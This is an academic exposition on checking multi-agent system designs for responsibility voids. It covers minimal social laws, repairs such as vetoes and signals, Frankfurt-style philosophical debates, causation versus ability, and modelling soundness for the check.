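| Law | Forbidden | Lawful schedules | Fish die on day 1 | Fish die on day 2 | Fish die on day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L0** | a1, a2, b2, b3, c1, c3 | 1, harmless | a and c, legally | a and b, legally | b and c, legally |
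| **L1** | a1, b2, c3 | 8, all harmless | a, legally | b, legally | c, legally |
| **L2** | a1, b2 | 12, one deadly | a, legally | b, legally | a, b and c, counterfactually |
| **L3** | a1 | 18, two deadly | a, legally | b and c, counterfactually | b and c, counterfactually |
| **L4** | nothing | 27, three deadly | nobody | nobody | nobody |

L0 gives each factory a fixed day, which is stricter than necessary. L1 keeps only one factory away from the river each day, and it stops being useful if any of its three bans is removed. L2 keeps factory a away on day 1 and b away on day 2, but the fish can still die on day 3 even if everyone obeys. Shi and Naumov name factory c as the agent who could have prevented this, by dumping on day 1 or 2. By their definition, a and b are also responsible, because a could have dumped safely on day 2 and b on day 1.

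L3 has a single ban, which stops factory a from dumping on day 1. Factories b and c can therefore each save the fish by dumping that day. Factory a has no safe day, because the other two may join it on day 2 or day 3. Without the ban, no factory has a safe day, so no smaller law is void-free.

Shi and Naumov prefer L3 to L1 because it leaves the factories room to agree on a schedule that suits their production. L3 allows 16 harmless schedules, while L1 allows eight. If the factories can't agree, either b or c can still save the fish by acting alone. But under L3 the fish can die without anyone breaking the law, and two factories can then blame each other.

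A ban can also close a void that no order of moves can. When two factories each have 20 kg of pollutant and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish, a law that forbids only A to dump is void-free. If A dumps, A has broken the law. If only B dumps, B could have saved the fish by holding back, because the law already required A to do so. The same repair works in the clemency procedure, where the law would forbid the board to refuse, but the governor then decides alone, without the safeguard the board was there to provide.

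Adding bans to a void-free law can create a void. Suppose the government closes the river on day 1, which forbids a1, b1 and c1. This law contains L3 but isn't void-free. The three factories now share two days, and whichever day a factory picks, the other two may pick it too, so no factory has a safe action. A designer who tightens a void-free law therefore has to check it again.

Safe actions also protect less than preventive ability does. Under L3, factory b may dump on day 1, trusting a to stay away, but the fish die if a breaks the law and c also dumps that day. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of building a rule into a model. A *regimenting* norm makes the forbidden choice ineffective, so the system stays in its current state. A *sanctioning* norm lets the choice go through but marks the resulting state with a fine. A safe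 action gives its owner preventive ability under a regimenting norm, because the others can no longer do what the law forbids. Under a sanctioning norm they still can, so the law guarantees only that somebody will be to blame. Which kind of norm a designer can achieve with learned agents is a separate question.

### Finding a small law

To find a law with few bans, Shi and Naumov translate the problem into one about hypergraphs, which are graphs whose edges can join any number of points. Each action becomes a point, and each harmful outcome becomes an edge that joins the actions taken in it. The dumping example has nine points and three edges:

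- {a1, b1, c1}
- {a2, b2, c2}
- {a3, b3, c3}

A law is useful exactly when it is a vertex cover, meaning it contains at least one point of every edge. No two of the three edges share a point, so a useful law needs at least three bans.

A law can be void-free without covering every edge, as long as it covers those that would make one particular action unsafe. To test an action d of some agent, Shi and Naumov keep only the harmful outcomes in which that agent takes d, and delete d from them. A law that leaves d lawful and covers the remaining edges makes d a safe action. For factory b dumping on day 1, the only remaining edge is {a1, c1}. L3 covers it by banning a1, and banning c1 would also work. A program can repeat this test for every action of every agent, also consider useful laws, and keep the smallest law it finds.

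One safe action is enough to prevent responsibility voids because all the agents choose at the same time. An agent with such an action could have used it to prevent whichever lawful harm occurred, so it is responsible for every such harm. This argument doesn't carry over to games with several steps, where a different agent may be able to prevent the harm on each path. Shi and Naumov prove their results only for games in which everyone acts once and simultaneously. The three-day cycle fits that description only if the factories commit to their days in advance.

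A program can decide in polynomial time whether a law is useful or void-free, and whether the designer could drop some of its bans without losing that property. But finding the smallest useful law or the smallest void-free law is NP-hard.

A program can, however, quickly find a law that is at most n times as large as necessary, where n is the number of agents. For useful laws, one method goes through the harmful outcomes and forbids every action in each outcome the law doesn't yet cover. The outcomes that trigger bans share no actions, so any useful law needs at least one ban for each of them, and this method uses at most n bans for each.

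Shi and Naumov also show that one can hardly do better. Guaranteeing any factor smaller than n is NP-hard for useful laws, as is guaranteeing any factor smaller than n − 1 for void-free laws with at least three agents. Both results assume the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproved claim that certain constraint puzzles are hard to solve even approximately. Finding the smallest law exactly is hard even without that assumption.

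### A law that forbids everything

Some repairs make agents responsible for harm without giving anyone the power to prevent it. Applied to the three factories, the simple method forbids all nine actions. The law then counts as void-free because all three factories are legally responsible whenever the fish die, but no factory can do anything lawful. A small law can have the same defect. Forbidding a1, a2 and a3 takes only three bans, as many as L1, and covers all three edges. But factory a has to dump on some day, so it breaks the law whatever it does and is to blame for every death.

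Shi and Naumov reply that such situations are uncommon, because in practice each agent usually has a default action that avoids the harm. The designer can start from a law that permits only the default actions and then drop bans one at a time, which keeps the default actions lawful. L0 is such a law, and dropping bans from it yields L1, L2 and L3. The law against factory a can't be reached this way because it bans a3, which L0 permits.

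Default actions can be missing when agents share the same actions, because a ban in this model applies to every agent who has the action. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and the harm is that they show the same side. The only useful law forbids both sides to both players. Shi and Naumov then give the players' actions separate names, so that the law can forbid heads to one player and tails to the other, much as traffic lights stop one direction while the other moves. However, the law then no longer treats the players alike. A and B don't have this problem, because the harm in their case is choosing different formats. Forbidding format 2 to both is a useful law, equivalent to the convention that a designer could write into their instructions.

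A designer can follow this reply to avoid bad laws, but the definition of a void-free law still allows them. It would be safer for the definition to require that a law leave every agent at least one action in every state. Much of the other work on rules for agents does this, calling a rule *reasonable* only if it meets that condition.

Even a reasonable law can hold an agent responsible for an outcome that it could not have prevented on its own. If the law forbids both 20 kg factories to dump and both do, both are legally responsible because they broke a rule, although neither could have guaranteed that the fish would live. A designer who also wants responsible agents to have had that ability can delete from the model only the actions that the system will block, and then run the ordinary check on what is left.

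### Adding an action

In the data example without an approver, both mismatches are voids for single agents. One repair is to let B write its half in both formats. B can then guarantee intact data whatever A picks, so B is responsible for every mismatch. Unlike a switch that halts the run, this action also delivers the data.

The repair gives B the option of preventing corruption, but B may not use it. *On Angels and Demons* (Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann, 2026) makes the same distinction with a computer system in which a user who types a wrong password gets stuck in an error state. An engineer with a limited budget can add a way back to the login page, but can't make the user take it. If the engineer instead removes the two connections that lead to an administrator's module, no user outside that module can reach it. Removing an option can make the harm impossible, but adding one can be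 enough to make a design void-free, because the check tests only whether somebody could have prevented the harm.

Giving an agent a new action never reduces what that agent can prevent, but it can reduce what others can prevent. Suppose H reviews every file before release and, to save time, the designer lets A publish files directly. Now neither agent can guarantee that corrupted data stays unpublished, because the other may publish it. H was always responsible in the original design, but the new one has a responsibility void.

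### Adding a signal or a channel

If H knows only that a file is ready, the designer can add a light that shows whether the formats match, without showing H the formats themselves. H can then halt exactly the runs that would deliver corrupted data, so the design passes the stricter check.

The repair is weaker if the signal comes from another agent. Suppose a monitor, M, sees the formats and reports to H, but could report falsely. H then can't be sure of stopping every corrupted file without also halting good ones, because a report of matching formats might be wrong. Only H and M together can guarantee this, so no single agent is responsible and the void remains under the stricter check. If the signal instead comes from a sensor that the designer can treat as part of the environment, H alone is responsible.

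A channel between A and B has a similar limit. It can make the pair eligible, but it closes no void for single agents.

A repair often has to give agents both information and new actions. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) extends the logic of Alur and colleagues with operators that grant actions to agents or revoke them. In one example, two robots have to carry an oxygen tank from a salon to the room of a patient called Bob. Going left from the salon leads to a balcony, then to Bob's room, then back to the salon. The tank moves only if both robots go in the same direction, and robot 2 can't go right, so they have to cross the balcony, which is too warm for the tank. If the designer gives robot 2 the ability to go right, they can reach Bob's room in one step.

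Now suppose robot 1 can tell only whether it is in Bob's room, from the strength of the Wi-Fi, and robot 2 can tell only whether it is on the balcony, from the temperature. The new ability is no longer enough, because robot 1 can't tell the salon, where it should go right, from the balcony, where it should go left. The table shows what happens if the designer grants the ability in different places.

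| Robot 2 can go right | Does robot 2 know they are in the salon? | Does robot 1 know? | Can they be sure of reaching Bob in one step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everywhere** | no | no | no |
| **Everywhere except Bob's room** | yes | no | no |
| **Only in the salon, and robot 1 knows this rule and when it applies** | yes | yes | yes |

Robot 2 learns where it is because agents in this model always know which actions they have. If it can go right, it isn't in Bob's room, and its thermometer rules out the balcony. Granting authority in an organisation can reveal information in the same way. This is useful here but may be unwelcome when the condition for the grant is confidential.

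Unless agents randomise, extra information can't open a void, because the check already assumes worst-case behaviour from everyone outside the coalition. But H has to wait for the signal, and if several agents receive it, several may be responsible for ignoring it. Some designs also withhold information on purpose. For example, committees vote by secret ballot to protect their members from pressure, and members would lose that protection if they voted in turn and in public.

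### Adding an agent with a veto

An approver who can halt a run closes any void for single agents, unless halting is itself a harm. An approver who sees the formats, as H does, also controls the outcome of every run in which the formats match. A designer may want to split that power between two approvers, H1 and H2, who see the formats and decide at the same time. The result depends on how their decisions combine.

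| Who can release the data | Responsible if corrupted data goes out | Responsible if good data stays blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **H alone** | H | H |
| **H1 and H2, only together** | H1 and H2 | nobody |
| **H1 or H2, each alone** | nobody | H1 and H2 |

If both approvers must agree to release a file, either can stop a corrupted one, but neither can guarantee that a good one goes out. If either can release a file alone, either can get a good one out, but neither can guarantee that a corrupted one is stopped. Splitting the decision on each file therefore moves the void from one harm to the other and adds diffusion of responsibility, as expected from the theorems about dictatorship. The designer can instead assign each file to one of the two approvers. One person is then responsible for both kinds of mistake on that file, and neither approver controls all the files.

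Approval also limits how fast the system can run. If A and B finish a file every minute and an approver needs five minutes to check one, the design needs five approvers to keep up. If the designer instead lets H approve files without checking them, the design still passes the pre-deployment check because H could have checked them, but H's approval makes it no safer.

### Searching for a repair automatically

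The void check is a formula in the logic of Alur and colleagues, so methods that search for small changes to make such a formula true can, in principle, be used to search for repairs. In *Changing the Rules of the Game*, the basic changes are to relabel a state, redirect a transition or add a state. Deciding whether a given series of changes makes the formula true takes polynomial time, but deciding whether any series up to a given length does so is NP-complete. The paper leaves constructing an actual repair to future work. Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann prove the same two results for changes that grant or revoke actions, when agents always know the state.

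For A and B, redirecting one transition is enough to remove the void. Suppose a converter keeps the data intact when A picks format 1 and B picks format 2. A can then guarantee intact data by picking 1, and B can guarantee it by picking 2. Both are therefore responsible in the one remaining mismatch, where A picks 2 and B picks 1, so the repair replaces the void with diffusion of responsibility.

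Before searching for the smallest repair, the designer has to specify which changes are possible in the real system. If the search can relabel any state, one of the smallest repairs is to stop labelling corrupted data as a harm. The search may also redirect a transition that no engineer could change, for example by making two colliding cars pass through each other.

Bans also differ in cost. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (Wu, Huang and Wang, 2026) lets the designer assign a value to each formula that a law makes true, then subtracts what the bans cost the agents. In the dumping example, suppose the designer values a void-free design at 10 and the absence of deaths at another 5. If each ban costs a factory 2, L1 is worth 15 − 6 = 9 and L3 is worth 10 − 2 = 8. If each ban costs 3, L1 is worth 6 and L3 is worth 7, so the looser law is better.

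In practice, only the factories know what a ban costs them, and they gain by exaggerating. Wu and colleagues therefore run an auction in which the designer pays agents to accept bans. They set the payments so that each agent does best on average by reporting its costs honestly, and no agent expects to lose by taking part. The payments also give agents a reason to accept a law, whereas most work since the 1990s has assumed that agents obey. Choosing the best law is computationally hard, but Wu and colleagues write the problem as an integer linear program, a standard form for which industry already has efficient solvers. Their model covers games with several steps, where a ban can apply in some states and not in others, but it assumes that all bans on a given agent cost that agent the same amount.

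Other methods use records of past runs, labelled good or bad, to find a norm that separates the two, or the smallest revision of an existing norm that does. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) proves that both problems are NP-complete. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes IRON, a method that creates coordination norms while a system is running and tries to avoid regulating more than necessary. Both approaches aim to stop bad runs, so a designer who uses either still needs the void check to find out who is responsible when a norm fails to stop one.

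### Choosing between repairs

Giving agents more information is usually the best repair to try first, because it removes no actions and can't create a void unless agents randomise. When two agents can each cause the harm alone, no order of moves will help, so the designer needs a ban, a new action or a veto. A veto is the easiest of these to add to an existing system, but it concentrates power most and does least to improve the agents subject to it.

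| Repair | Freedom | Speed | Diffusion | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Order** | agents keep all their actions | later agents wait for earlier ones | can add it, never removes it without randomising | shifts power to agents who act late |
| **Law** | agents lose actions, fewer if the designer tolerates lawful harms | no waiting | depends on the law: none under L1, up to three factories under L2 | can leave one agent to decide alone |
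| **New action** | agents gain actions | extra work, such as writing two formats | adds it if several agents can use the action | can take preventive ability away from others |
| **Signal or channel** | no actions lost, but less privacy and independence | agents wait for the signal | adds it if several agents receive the signal | gives influence to an agent that sends the signal |
| **Veto** | others' work depends on approval | every run waits for the approver | none with one approver, but two share it if both must agree | highest with one approver, lower if several divide the files |

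## Does the ability to prevent harm make an agent responsible?

Adding an approver with a veto makes almost any design pass the check, but it may be unfair to blame that approver for every harm that follows. To read the result as a statement about moral responsibility, a designer has to accept four premises:

1. An agent is responsible for a harm only if it could have avoided it.
2. An agent could have avoided a harm only if it had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did.
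3. An agent that had such a strategy, and knew that it would work, is responsible if the harm occurs.
4. The agents in the model are able to bear responsibility.

If premise 1 or 2 is false, the check may report a void even though somebody is responsible. If premise 3 or 4 is false, a design may pass even though nobody deserves the blame.

### Responsibility without an alternative

Ordinary judgement supports the idea that an agent is responsible only if it could have acted otherwise. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), Kurt steals John's lunch. We stop blaming Kurt if we learn that a bully forced him to or that somebody had brainwashed him.

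Papers on responsibility in multi-agent systems, including work by Shi and *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* by Karimian, Khan and Lespérance (2026), cite Frankfurt for the principle of alternate possibilities, which holds that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt named the principle in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) in order to reject it.

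His argument begins with Jones, who decides to do something for his own reasons before somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones forgets his decision and acts only out of fear, he is not responsible. If he acts on his earlier decision and the threat plays no part, he is responsible, even though he would have given in to the threat anyway. One could object that Jones still had an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty.

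Frankfurt therefore changes the case. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and watches him make up his mind. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will force him, by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but it seems clear that he is as responsible as he would have been without Black there. Frankfurt's explanation is that coercion usually both removes a person's alternatives and makes the person act. Only being made to act excuses the person, and Black removes Jones's alternatives without making him act.

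Several replies argue that Jones still has an alternative. Black needs a sign of what Jones is about to decide, such as the facial twitch Frankfurt suggests. According to the "flicker of freedom" reply, described in *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, Jones could at least have avoided producing the sign. A newer version holds that Jones is responsible for performing the action *on his own*, and that he could have omitted to do that. *Frankfurt Cases*, a 2017 article, defends a reply of this kind by comparing it with cases of omission. In *The Robustness Requirement on Alternative Possibilities*, Cyr objects that the omission is not a robust enough alternative to matter.

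David Widerker and Robert Kane object to the case itself. If the sign guarantees Jones's decision, then something had already settled it, and people who think responsibility requires an open future will deny that he is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee his decision, he can still decide otherwise after giving it. *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) offers a new example designed to escape this objection. Kaiserman's *Alternative possibilities in context* considers whether Jones could have acted otherwise in another sense, and concludes that this reply fails too. The dispute remains open. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* calls Frankfurt's argument bad but agrees with him that responsibility is compatible with determinism.

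If we model Jones and Black as agents who act in turn, and the harm is what Black wants, then when Jones causes the harm himself, neither agent could have prevented it alone. Black might have stepped in if Jones had held back, and Jones might have gone ahead whatever Black did. The check therefore reports a void for single agents, even though Jones caused the harm willingly.

The clemency procedure has the same structure when the board refuses an innocent prisoner and the governor would have refused as well, except that the board could have acted otherwise. It could have supported the petition, though this would not have changed the outcome. A defender of the principle can therefore say that the board is responsible for its refusal but not for the prisoner's staying in prison. The check concerns outcomes, so on this view the void is real. On Frankfurt's view, the void is only a lack of power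 to prevent the outcome, and the board may still be to blame. Either way, a designer who wants to prevent the harm has a reason to close the void.

### A guarantee or one's best effort

Even if an agent must have had an alternative to be responsible, that alternative may not have to guarantee that the harm is prevented. If a guarantee is required, responsibility in the clemency case depends on who decides last, even though the board and the governor each do the same thing for the same reasons in either order. The governor is responsible for refusing the petition if the board has already supported it, but if the governor decides first, only the board can be responsible.

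Responsibility for seeing to an outcome falls on whichever of the two refuses, so it avoids this result when no third agent is involved. Shi arrives at the definition by rejecting two simpler ones. The first makes an agent responsible for an outcome if he follows a plan that guarantees it. But if the board refuses, the governor never acts, so nobody can observe his plan, and blaming him for it would mean punishing him for a thought. The second makes the agent whose choice removed the last chance of a different outcome responsible. Under it, a doctor who neglected a patient for six days and cured him on the seventh would get full credit, although the patient might have died on any of those six days. Shi's definition therefore also requires a lasting ability to guarantee the outcome.

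Braham and van Hees require that the agent had an option less likely to contribute to the outcome, even if that option would not have guaranteed prevention. They count an action as a contribution if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome.

Voting shows how much the tests differ. Karimian and colleagues mention a vote in which a candidate needs six of ten votes and gets seven. Suppose the harm is this candidate's election and everyone votes at the same time.

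| Who is responsible as an individual | Candidate gets six votes | Candidate gets seven votes |
|---|---|---|
| **Anyone who could have prevented the election whatever the others did** | nobody | nobody |
| **Anyone who saw to the election** | nobody | nobody |
| **Anyone who could have prevented it, given how the others voted** | each of the six | nobody |
| **Anyone who contributed and had an option less likely to contribute** | each of the six | each of the seven |

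No single vote can guarantee either result, so no voter is responsible under the tests in the first two rows. Under the test in the third row, one extra supporter means that nobody is responsible, which is hard to defend. Under Braham and van Hees's test, in the last row, every supporter is responsible, because each vote for the candidate was a necessary part of some group of six votes and a vote against would have contributed nothing.

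Their result is the most plausible one for assigning blame. It is less useful for prevention, because no supporter could have kept the candidate out alone. Checking coalitions shows the designer how many voters must act together. As in the earlier congress of ten members, it takes five to be sure of blocking the result. A void for single agents therefore means that nobody could stop the harm alone, but several people may still be to blame.

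### Able agents who are not to blame

Some agents who could have prevented a harm, and knew how, do not deserve blame for it. Under the published definitions, agents can be responsible in four kinds of case where people would ordinarily excuse them.

Suppose a cleaner in a data centre knows which plug powers a server that runs trading software. She can prevent every loss the software could cause by unplugging the server immediately, and she knows that this would work. By the earlier result about off switches, she has preventive ability from the start, even though she has no reason to expect a loss. The definitions require an agent to know that a strategy would prevent the harm, but not to know that there is any harm to prevent. The stricter check, which protects harmless runs, excludes the cleaner because she can't tell a harmful run from a harmless one.

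Information does not always settle who is responsible. Karimian and colleagues mention a muddy child whom several bystanders could help, and suggest that a daycare worker should bear more responsibility than the others because of her obligations. The formal definition treats all the bystanders alike, so a designer who wants to distinguish between them needs a record of each one's duties, as in the definition of accountability for assigned tasks.

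Suppose the approver H can open each file before releasing it but relies on a monitor whose last 10,000 reports were correct. The monitor then makes a mistake, and H releases corrupted data. H is responsible under the definition, because opening the file would have revealed the problem whatever the monitor reported. But the monitor exists so that H does not have to open every file. Because the definition treats other agents as opponents, a board that can't rely on a governor is not responsible, but an approver who sensibly relied on a monitor is.

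Braham and van Hees hold that a bank teller is not responsible for a robbery that he could have stopped only by seriously risking his life. The games in the check don't represent an action's risks to the agent, so resisting the robber would count as a strategy like any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case in which a mugger demands a man's money or his life. In one sense the man could have kept his wallet, because he controlled his arm, but in another he had no choice. There is no clear point at which a threat becomes strong enough to remove an alternative.

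A designer can still limit which agents the check counts as responsible by deleting actions that nobody could reasonably demand. When testing whether the teller could have prevented the robbery, the designer should delete only the teller's own unreasonable actions. If the designer also deleted the robber's option of shooting, refusing would wrongly appear safe for the teller in the model.

Kerkhove (2025), in *Causality in Multi-Agent Systems*, imagines a self-driving car whose driver must pay attention at all times. A storm knocks down a tree, and the car hits it while the driver is distracted. Kerkhove asks whether we should blame the driver, who should have been watching; the car, which should normally drive safely without help; or the storm. A check for responsibility voids would find none here if the model lets the driver brake at any moment.

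The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A designer could exploit this by adding a supervisor whose main function is to be responsible. The design would pass the check even if the supervisor had one second to react or had to watch a screen where nothing happened for months.

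One remedy is to make the model more accurate. If the driver can brake only in states where he has noticed the tree in time, and nothing he could have done earlier would have ensured that he noticed it, the void reappears. The case is different if he chose to look at his phone, because he could have watched the road. The model should therefore include what the supervisor can do to stay informed, and should not assume that people can stay alert for longer than they normally do.

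Shi's logic can also express who put the supervisor in that position, because its formulas can be nested. If the board supports a petition and the governor refuses it, the governor is responsible for the prisoner staying in prison. The board is counterfactually responsible for the governor being responsible, since it could have prevented this by refusing the petition itself. A designer who gives a supervisor a stop button is responsible in the same sense, if the model includes the designer as an agent. But the board did nothing wrong by supporting the petition, so the formula shows who handed over the decision but not whether doing so was wrong.

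### Ability and causation

Another objection to the third premise is that an agent may have been able to prevent a harm without having done anything to cause it. Philosophers and computer scientists use the term *actual causation* for what caused a particular event, rather than what tends to cause events of that kind. Under the simplest test, the "but-for" test, an agent's action caused an event if the event would not have occurred had the agent acted differently. This test gives the wrong answer when a backup would have caused the event anyway. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition handles backups by allowing us to hold some other facts as they actually were while we imagine the agent acting differently.

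Karimian and colleagues give an example in which one agent is a backup for another. Two killers each put half of a lethal dose into a drink. A waiter serves it, and a guard who could have intervened does nothing. The second killer had planned to serve the drink if the waiter didn't. The harm is an attempted murder, which requires a full dose and somebody to serve the drink.

Under the but-for test, the waiter's action was not a cause, because the second killer would have served the drink if she had not. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, we can hold fixed the fact that the second killer did not serve it. There would then have been no attempt if the waiter had not served the drink, so her action was a cause.

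Karimian and colleagues define causation differently. They find the smallest sets of moves that were enough to bring about the harm, then work backwards to the moves that made those possible. In the vote where seven people support the candidate, any six of their votes form such a set. The waiter is again a cause, but the guard is not, because doing nothing never counts as a cause. They compare this with *strategic* responsibility, which is close to the passive responsibility described earlier and keeps everyone else's strategies the same. An agent or group has *combined* responsibility if it is responsible in both senses.

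| | Causal | Strategic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The two killers** | yes | yes | yes |
| **The waiter** | yes | no | no |
| **The guard** | no | yes | no |

The example proves that neither causal nor strategic responsibility implies the other. The check's test requires a strategy that works whatever the others do. Its results match the middle column, so it classifies the guard the same way as the killers.

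Combined responsibility corrects this, but it can excuse too much. If the guard's job was to protect the victim, he seems to be at fault, like a lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer. It also clears the waiter for a questionable reason. Karimian and colleagues regard her as an innocent bystander, but under their definition she escapes strategic responsibility because the second killer was ready to replace her. She would escape it even if she had known about the poison and served the drink gladly. She would then resemble Frankfurt's Jones, with the second killer in the role of Black.

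Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, connect the two approaches with a theorem. They start from a causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from others, and turn it into a concurrent game structure. Each agent controls one variable and acts after the agents whose variables affect its own. They prove that a group is a but-for cause of an outcome if and only if it had a strategy to avoid the outcome, provided that all other agents follow the equations.

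Their example is a car with a human driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant. The car hits an obstacle only if both the driver and the assistant keep driving. An attentive driver brakes for an obstacle, and the assistant brakes if the detector sends a signal. In the scenario, the driver is distracted, the detector sends a signal and the assistant brakes. Both the signal and the braking are but-for causes of the car avoiding a collision.

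Suppose instead that the detector fails to send a signal, so the car hits the obstacle.

| | But-for cause of the collision | Could have prevented it whatever the others did |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver** | yes | yes |
| **Driving assistant** | yes | yes |
| **Obstacle detector** | yes | no |

The detector is a cause because the assistant, following its rule, would have braked if the detector had sent a signal. But the detector could not guarantee safety, since in the game the assistant may ignore the signal. The theorem keeps the other agents' rules fixed, so they can still react to what the group does, while the check lets them do anything.

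The theorem needs a small correction. Its equivalence holds only for groups with no surplus members, because the definition of a cause excludes all other groups. The driver and the detector together had a strategy to avoid the collision, but the pair is not a cause, since the driver alone had one.

A similar theorem covers causes under Halpern and Pearl's definition. If the facts held fixed are other agents' actions, the group that had the strategy also includes those agents. In the poisoned drink case, the waiter's action is a cause if the second killer's inaction is held fixed, and the two could have avoided the attempt by both refusing to serve. Kerkhove and colleagues prove these results for models without chance or circular dependencies, so the results don't yet cover the probabilistic designs discussed earlier.

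An investigator can use the causal test after a harm to find who contributed to it. Before deployment, the check's stricter test is more useful, because a designer who relies on the detector must also rely on the assistant to respond.

### Whether AI agents can be responsible

The formal definitions count anything with a choice of actions as an agent. The obstacle detector in the car example is therefore an agent, but it would make no sense to blame it for the collision. Even if a game shows that a component was able to prevent a harm, the component may not be the kind of thing that can be responsible.

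Braham and van Hees require a responsible agent to be able to act intentionally, plan and tell right from wrong. An argument for including AI agents can start from these abilities, since a software agent, unlike a detector, may make plans, follow rules about what it must not do and explain its choices. Braham and van Hees also describe holding a person responsible as a signal that she should change or maintain her conduct. Developers can change a software agent's conduct after a failure, so blaming the agent could have a similar function.

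The case against starts from the view, adopted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that to be responsible is to be a proper object of attitudes such as resentment, indignation and forgiveness. Resenting a program seems out of place unless it can understand why people resent it. Retraining the program would be a repair, like recalibrating the detector, and would not compensate anybody. A program that can make plans and apply rules may still be unable to tell right from wrong, because it can apply a rule without grasping the reason for it. This seems the stronger case at present, but it depends on what a given system can understand, which the game does not represent.

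The usual alternative is to pass responsibility to the system's designers, owners or manufacturers. They chose to build or use the system, they profit from it, and they can pay for the damage. Matthias would object that they may have had too little control over a learning machine to deserve blame. Both points can be accepted if compensation is separated from blame, since an owner may reasonably have to pay for a harm they could not have foreseen.

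Including the owner in the model does not help much. If the owner can decide not to deploy the system, he can prevent every harm it could cause, so the design passes the check for the same reason that a design with an off switch does. If the manufacturer could also have refused to supply the system, both are responsible for every harm, and each can blame the other. If the model leaves out these decisions, the owner cannot prevent any harm in the model, and only a legal rule makes him answerable.

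A designer can avoid taking a side by running the check twice, first treating all agents as eligible to be held responsible and then only people. Suppose a program approves every file in the data example and nobody else can stop a release. The design passes the first check, because the program could have stopped the release, and fails the second. The designer then knows that only the program can prevent the harm, and that people may be unable to hold it responsible.

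### What a pass supports

If a system passes the check, then on every path to harm in the model, some eligible agent or group could have prevented the harm. Passing doesn't show that they will prevent it, or that blaming them would be just.

To justify blame, the designer needs evidence that each agent the passing result depends on had a reason to expect the harm, enough time to act, and a way to prevent it without undue burden. An agent that did nothing to bring about the harm must also have had a duty to intervene. The designer can build some of these conditions into the model before the check by removing actions that the agent could not reasonably take or would learn about too late. The designer must determine separately whether the agent can bear responsibility at all.

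## From the model to learned agents

The check examines a game that the designer has written down, so a pass applies to the real system only as far as the game describes it. Some errors in the description hide real voids, while others only make the program report voids that don't exist. A designer who knows which errors are which can therefore use an inexact description and, when in doubt, risk only false reports.

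### Errors that hide a void

A model is *sound* for the void check if every design that passes in the model is also void-free in reality. Three conditions ensure this:

- The model contains every real path to harm.
- Agents outside the coalition under test can do at least as much in the model as in reality, and every action can have at least the results it can really have.
- The coalition under test can do and know no more in the model than in reality.

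Any real path to harm is also a path in such a model. If the design passes there, some eligible coalition has preventive ability in at least one state on that path. In reality, the coalition also has the actions and information its strategy needs. The strategy works against everything the other agents can do in the model, which includes everything they can do in reality, so the coalition has preventive ability in reality too.

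The same agent can be a member of the coalition in one test and an outsider in the next. In the data example, A and B each choose a format, and H sees the formats and then releases the data or halts the run. H is the coalition when the program tests H and an outsider when it tests A. The designer therefore needs one list of the actions each agent certainly has and another of the actions it might have. If nobody is sure whether A can publish files directly, that action goes only on A's second list. The program then lets A use the action against H's plan when it tests H, but leaves the action out when it tests what A can prevent.

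The original design passes with single agents because H can stop every corrupted file. The table shows four errors that would let the design pass even though the real system has a void.

| Error | In the model | In the real system |
|---|---|---|
| **Exaggerates what H can do** | H can halt any release | the file goes out before H's command takes effect |
| **Exaggerates what H knows** | H sees both formats | H sees only that the data is ready |
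| **Leaves out an action of A** | A only writes its half | A can also publish the file while H is deciding |
| **Leaves out a path to harm** | data reaches customers only if H releases it | a nightly backup sends customers every file, finished or not |

With the second error, the void appears only under the stricter check, which protects harmless runs. With the other three errors, no single agent can stop the corrupted data, so the ordinary check would have found a void if the model had been correct.

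Errors in the opposite direction do less harm. If the model lets A publish directly but A's account lacks permission, the program reports a void that doesn't exist. The designer then either makes an unnecessary repair or looks up the permission and corrects the model.

Counting too many outcomes as harms is also safe, but only in the ordinary check. Suppose H can't see the formats and the model treats every released file as corrupted. The only harmless runs in the model are then those that H halts, so always halting blocks none of them. The design passes the stricter check, even though always halting would block all the good data in reality.

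### Merging states

The full game is often too large to check, so designers have to simplify the model, usually by merging similar states into groups. The theory of how to do this safely uses the same two lists of actions. *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and colleagues, 2023) develops this theory for a logic more expressive than Alur and colleagues'.

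After merging, an action may lead to different places from different states in the same group. The program therefore records two kinds of transition. A *may* transition leads to a group that the action reaches from at least one state in the current group, and a *must* transition to a group that it reaches from all of them. An action that has no must transition somewhere may drop off the list of actions that agents certainly have. The answer to a question about a coalition's ability then has three possible values:

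- *True* if the coalition has a strategy, using only actions it certainly has, that succeeds on every path that may occur, whatever the others might do.
- *False* if every strategy it might have fails on some path that must be possible, given actions the others certainly have.
- *Undefined* otherwise.

Belardinelli and colleagues prove that a true or false answer in the merged model is always correct for the original one.

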